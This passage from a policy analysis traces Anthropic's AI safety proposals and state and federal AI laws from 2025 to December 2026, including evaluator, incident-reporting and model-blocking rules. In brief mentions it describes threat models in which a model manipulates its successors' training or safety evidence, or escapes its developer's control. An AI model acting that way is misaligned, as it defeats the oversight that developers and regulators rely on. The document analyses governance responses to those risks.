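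The right makes sense for honest mistakes. When Anthropic rewrote its RSP in October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. A company that faced a fine for each such admission would admit fewer lapses. Under the 2025 proposal, a developer that disclosed a lapse and repaired it within 30 days would owe nothing. But some lapses can't be repaired. A developer that tests an open-weight model a month late can't recall the weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

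Finally, a developer might use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. It would have to publish the SDF under which it was developing the model, but the system card and the confirmation of compliance are due at "deployment", which Anthropic did not define. If deployment means public release, outsiders would learn nothing about this particular model until then. The term could also include internal use, since Anthropic's own RSP at the time applied its deployment standards to employees as well as customers. A legislature should define it that way, because some of the worst risks arise inside the company. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes how a model that a developer relies on heavily could manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence about their safety.

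### What Anthropic gave up, and why

The proposal easily meets the October essay's demand for a simple and narrow law, but it weakens the essay's other two elements. Verification now relies on companies certifying their own disclosures, with a legal penalty for lying. The incentive to adopt strong precautions is largely gone, apart from the pressure of being publicly compared with other companies.

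Anthropic also left out several duties that SB 1047 contained. Developers would not need outside evaluations of their models or outside audits of their compliance. They would not have to report safety incidents, although Anthropic had accepted such a duty in July 2024. Their Secure Development Frameworks would not have to include protections against the theft of model weights. The framework would also give no one the power to stop a release, even if the system card showed the model to be dangerous.

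Anthropic defended this restraint in the announcement, arguing that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It said that agreeing on better standards could take months or years, and that the country needed interim measures. Disclosure would also give policymakers evidence on whether to regulate further, at a time when people disagreed about whether AI posed catastrophic risks at all.

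The argument about evaluation methods is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but it doesn't justify leaving out audits to check that a company ran the tests it promised, or a duty to report a stolen model. Politics may better explain those omissions. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) described the administration Anthropic was writing for as focused on competition and "not interested in strict rules".

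### Responses to the proposal

The framework seems to have drawn little substantial comment. Axios called transparency a "light-touch" approach and wondered how many of the companies' ideas would appear in the administration's forthcoming AI action plan. The newsletter Last Week in AI Policy found the framework "very light on detail" but accepted that this was deliberate. Its article *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025) treated the SDF as another term for an RSP and described the proposal as a sign that Anthropic wanted more influence on policy.

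Anthropic had asked start-ups for their views on the thresholds, but no prominent start-up or investor appears to have answered publicly. The large safety groups also paid little attention to the proposal, perhaps because they were busy with state bills that went further.

The marketing consultancy Winsome Marketing was more sceptical. It called the framework good policy that happened to be great business for Anthropic, and argued that the thresholds created a "regulatory moat" around the few companies already building the most powerful systems. But a regulatory moat protects established companies by making it expensive for newcomers to enter the market, and this framework would instead place the duties on established companies and exempt newcomers until they grew large.

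### The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's own policy

In the announcement, Anthropic claimed that a law would ensure that disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful". Seven months later it rewrote its own safety framework, which shows how much such a legal guarantee would have mattered.

The RSP in force in July 2025 still contained the commitment to pause. If Anthropic could not apply the required safeguards or an equivalent stopgap, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause the training of comparable models. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection.

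Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause and now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead, or when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. A later revision adds that Anthropic remains free to pause at other times.

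Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high. Second, Washington had become hostile to regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

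The ambiguity is also a problem for the July 2025 proposal, because Anthropic had hoped that published test results would show policymakers whether they needed to regulate further. If the developer cannot tell from its own results whether a model has crossed a threshold, a legislator reading a summary will not be able to either.

The proposed law would have permitted nearly all of the rewrite.

| Change in version 3.0 | Under the July 2025 proposal |
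|---|---|
| Drops the general commitment to pause | Allowed |
| Moves protection against theft by states from Anthropic's commitments to its advice for the industry | Allowed |
| Removes radiological and nuclear risks | Not allowed, unless another document covered them |
| Removes references to cyber operations | Allowed, because the proposal omitted human-directed cyberattacks |
| Adds a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals | Allowed, but not required |
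| Adds a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models | Allowed, but not required |

An SDF would have to address the process for changing it, but nothing in the outline prevents a company from weakening it. Anthropic would have had to publish the new version and follow it. The law would therefore have stopped a company from hiding its policy, which has some value because readers could compare the old and new versions, but it would not have held the company to any promise that became inconvenient. The loss of the cyber references looked odd six weeks later, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking abilities, a danger that neither Anthropic's RSP nor its proposed law named.

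Even the rule on nuclear and radiological risks would have been easy to satisfy. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes a separate document that Anthropic had already published to comply with the state's new transparency law. Version 3.0 of the RSP says that Anthropic will use such documents to meet legal duties that go beyond the policy. Under the July 2025 proposal, a company could likewise publish an SDF that promised little and keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, where breaking them carried no penalty. The proposal would encourage this, because a company that promised less in its SDF would run less risk of violating it.

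The rewrite drew far livelier reactions than the framework. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he acknowledged that people could easily have thought it more binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic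 Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

The most careful assessment was Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. They disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They later warmed to it, noting that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection and arguing that honesty about its limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, which explain why the company decided to go ahead with a model. But Anthropic still set its own goals, judged its own progress and chose what to redact, and outside review was compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic has since given up a little of this control. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body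 that oversees the company's mission, can now request an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

Williams and Freund also concluded that if Anthropic could not act safely alone because its competitors would not follow, then by its own logic it should have been pushing harder for strong regulation. Anthropic had partly conceded this in version 3.0, which said the best arrangement was probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Its July 2025 proposal left developers to judge adequacy themselves.

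## State laws and Anthropic's stronger 2026 proposals

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, California law already required much of what the company had proposed in July 2025. Senator Wiener had followed SB 1047 with a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, Newsom signed it, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to large companies whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. As Anthropic explained in its endorsement, each company must publish a safety framework and, before deploying a powerful new model, a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. A company that breaks the commitments in its framework faces financial penalties. The law also protects employees who report violations or specific and substantial dangers to the public.

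The July 2025 outline contained versions of all these duties, but SB 53 adds two more. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must give it confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

The resemblance does not prove that Anthropic shaped the law. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom assembled a working group of academics and industry experts, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener used disclosure rules to put that into practice. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had also adopted safety frameworks by then, so legislators could have taken the idea from any of them.

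Amodei claims a more direct influence on SB 53. In his December 2026 reply to Bullock, which 凤凰网科技 translated, he says Anthropic wrote an earlier, stronger draft that became one of the inputs to the bill. He says the bill's authors then had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be at least neutral. He does not say what the draft contained or how much of it ended up in the bill. Anthropic's endorsement asked for fairly modest improvements: a better way to decide which models to cover, more detail about tests and safeguards, and a power for regulators to update the rules. It did not ask for outside audits or a power to stop a release, though a company endorsing a bill may not state all its complaints.

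Anthropic published its compliance framework before the law took effect. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. The framework is weak evidence that the law works, because Anthropic was already publishing most of this information voluntarily. A company that had disclosed little before 2026 would be a better test. Outsiders will also struggle to count incidents or judge how candid companies are about internal models, because that information goes to the state in confidence.

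### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Anthropic had asked California to extend the same 72-hour limit in SB 1047 to 15 days, but Amodei lists RAISE among the laws the company helped to pass. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, so bad publicity will probably deter companies more than the fine.

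Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have required them in California.

Amodei told Bullock that Anthropic had played a key part in passing the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country. He also said SB 53 had made it possible to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. If his account is right, Anthropic's view of audits had changed a good deal since August 2024, when SB 1047's audit rules were among its main remaining concerns.

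### The Advanced AI Framework of June 2026

Amodei explained the change in his June 2026 essay. He wrote that transparency had been the right policy while nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He now thought the risks were clear enough to target, chiefly because of Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was time to go "beyond transparency". He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers.

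This follows from Anthropic's 2025 argument that disclosure would show whether stricter rules were needed. But the evidence Amodei emphasised came from his own company's model, and he cited nothing that a transparency law had forced a competitor to reveal.

The accompanying proposal, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a high-spending laboratory with no sales, but a small company with a dangerous model would still be exempt. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed for such a model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

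The framework focuses on biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. Unlike the 2025 outline, it covers human-directed cyberattacks but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Developers would still publish safety frameworks and system cards. At least every six months, they would also publish a risk report covering all the models they offer to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. The report would estimate the risk remaining after safeguards and include enough of the reasoning for a reader to reach roughly the same conclusion as someone with full access. This standard is demanding because most readers cannot test the models themselves.

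Anthropic therefore wants an independent evaluator to check the report. Each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then say in a published review whether it agreed with the developer's risk estimate and whether the redactions were appropriate. The developer could not stop it from publishing criticism, except to protect confidential information.

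Developers would have a reason to choose lenient evaluators. To discourage this, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund. It asks governments only to explore licensing them, and admits that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist.

#### Blocking a model

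Anthropic offered a range of options for stopping a dangerous release and did not choose between them. In the main one, a government agency could act if:

- the developer had not completed or published the required documents or evaluation;
- the evaluator was biased or unqualified;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

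The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, a legislature could require the agency to seek these remedies in court, limit it to the listed violations, or give developers a fast appeal.

Limiting the agency to the list could leave it unable to act on a serious risk. Suppose a developer and a competent evaluator both conclude that a model is safe, but government scientists discover that it can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If the documents are complete, the agency could do nothing under this law, because neither assessment found a significant risk. The limit would protect developers from political interference, but it would also stop officials from acting on the best evidence they had.

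Anthropic was stricter on preemption, arguing that Congress should override state laws only if it enacts a rigorous federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and then only for the specific functions the federal law covers. It also argued that courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states, and that a company that complies with the federal rules should still be liable under state law.

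| | Anthropic's outline, July 2025 | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Large developers; suggested thresholds of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in R&D or capital spending | Large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI R&D spending |
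| Risks | CBRN weapons; models acting on their own | Mass casualties or very large financial damage | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated R&D |
| Publication | Safety framework, system cards, certification of compliance | Safety framework, reports on new models | Safety framework, system cards, risk reports at least every six months |
| Incidents | No duty to report | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
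| Outside evaluation | None | None | At least one independent evaluator, regularly |
| Power to block | None | None | Several options, with limits on the agency |

### The leaked federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft was weaker than the framework in some important respects.

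To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

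The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would probably have displaced the Illinois audits that Amodei says Anthropic helped secure.

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker and suspected that the company's business interests had won. He complained that the draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and that it arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. He also feared that a weak federal law would prevent a stronger one later.

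Charlie Bullock of LawAI argued that, without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned in June of nearly the same problem, which it called "evaluator shopping". Nathan Calvin of Encode said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". He did not oppose all preemption, since he had been willing in 2025 to let a strong federal law override state laws.

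Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on X. He said that congressional offices had asked to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He promised to rewrite the preemption clause to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. But he said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that did not restrain the states.

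Cimino argued that the power to block a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, as they do when the government acts against urgent dangers in workplaces. He conceded that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He also said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers intact. If that is right, the Commerce Department could still have issued its June order against Fable 5, and Hashim's claim that blocking would become harder is less convincing. But a clause that stops other officials from suspending models would at least give a developer grounds to fight such an order.

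Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied with Cimino's reply. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argued that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept, whatever else it would like to have. He also rejected the workplace comparison, because a mistake with a frontier model might be irreversible. The government, he said, should be able to take a model down before arguing about it, under a formal procedure that lets the developer go to court quickly. He noted that even workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

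Mowshowitz is right that the shutdown should come before the hearing, provided the hearing follows quickly. Shutting down a safe model for a week costs money and annoys customers, as the Fable 5 episode showed, but a dangerous model left running for that week could do irreparable harm.

The word "imminent" makes the problem worse. An evaluator might find that a model can guide a novice through making a lethal virus, when nobody knows of anyone planning to try. The possible harm is enormous, but a court could reasonably decide that it is not imminent. The June framework required only a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and mentioned imminence only as a reason for faster or temporary court action.

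Cimino defended the figures of $1 billion and 50 people by saying that they came from California law, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. But California law uses them to help determine which risks a company must write about. Anthropic's draft used them to determine when the government may stop a release, and setting the threshold too high is much more dangerous there.

#### Amodei's defence

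In his December reply to Bullock, Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes. He said that Anthropic should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill and that the preemption clause was too broad. He admitted that he had not read the draft, which he described as a quick attempt to turn the June framework into legislative language. His account makes it more believable that the draft did not reflect Anthropic's full position, but it is a poor excuse for showing the draft to Congress.

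Amodei also argued that requiring the government to go to court could make regulation stricter. He said that agencies with arbitrary power over releases do not have to follow a disciplined process and may approve products too easily, while agencies that must justify their decisions to someone, such as a court, are often more rigorous. He warned critics against assuming that Anthropic's position on such questions merely served its commercial interests.

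Amodei's argument has some merit, because an agency that can approve or reject a model without giving reasons can also approve one as a political favour. But under the leaked draft, the Commerce Department would have to justify itself to a judge only when it wanted to block a model. It could let a dangerous one through without explanation, so a cautious official would have a good reason to do nothing. The argument better supports a law that requires the agency to publish its reasons for every decision and lets outsiders challenge approvals as well as refusals.

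### The November principles and the federal bills

Amodei had already set out a stronger position on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry needed to slow down enough to proceed safely. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five principles he proposed for legislation:

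1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, under a well-defined procedure.
3. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
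4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. Developers might, for example, have to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Licensed testers would address Bullock's main objection to the October draft. The power over internal models goes well beyond anything Anthropic proposed in June. Amodei also told Bullock that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, whereas the June framework would have let a strong federal law displace state rules on the same functions.

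The proposed waiting period might not achieve much. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days for its own models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI could speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might provide an extra year or two.

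Those figures depend on one speculative model, but the reason behind them is simple. While a company waits to use its new system, its researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Most of the delay would therefore have to come from the fifth principle. That principle may also be the hardest to turn into law, because legislators would have to define and measure progress across the whole industry.

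Congress had not passed any of this by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models.

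The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to Amodei's principles. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass, and that a bipartisan bill is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.
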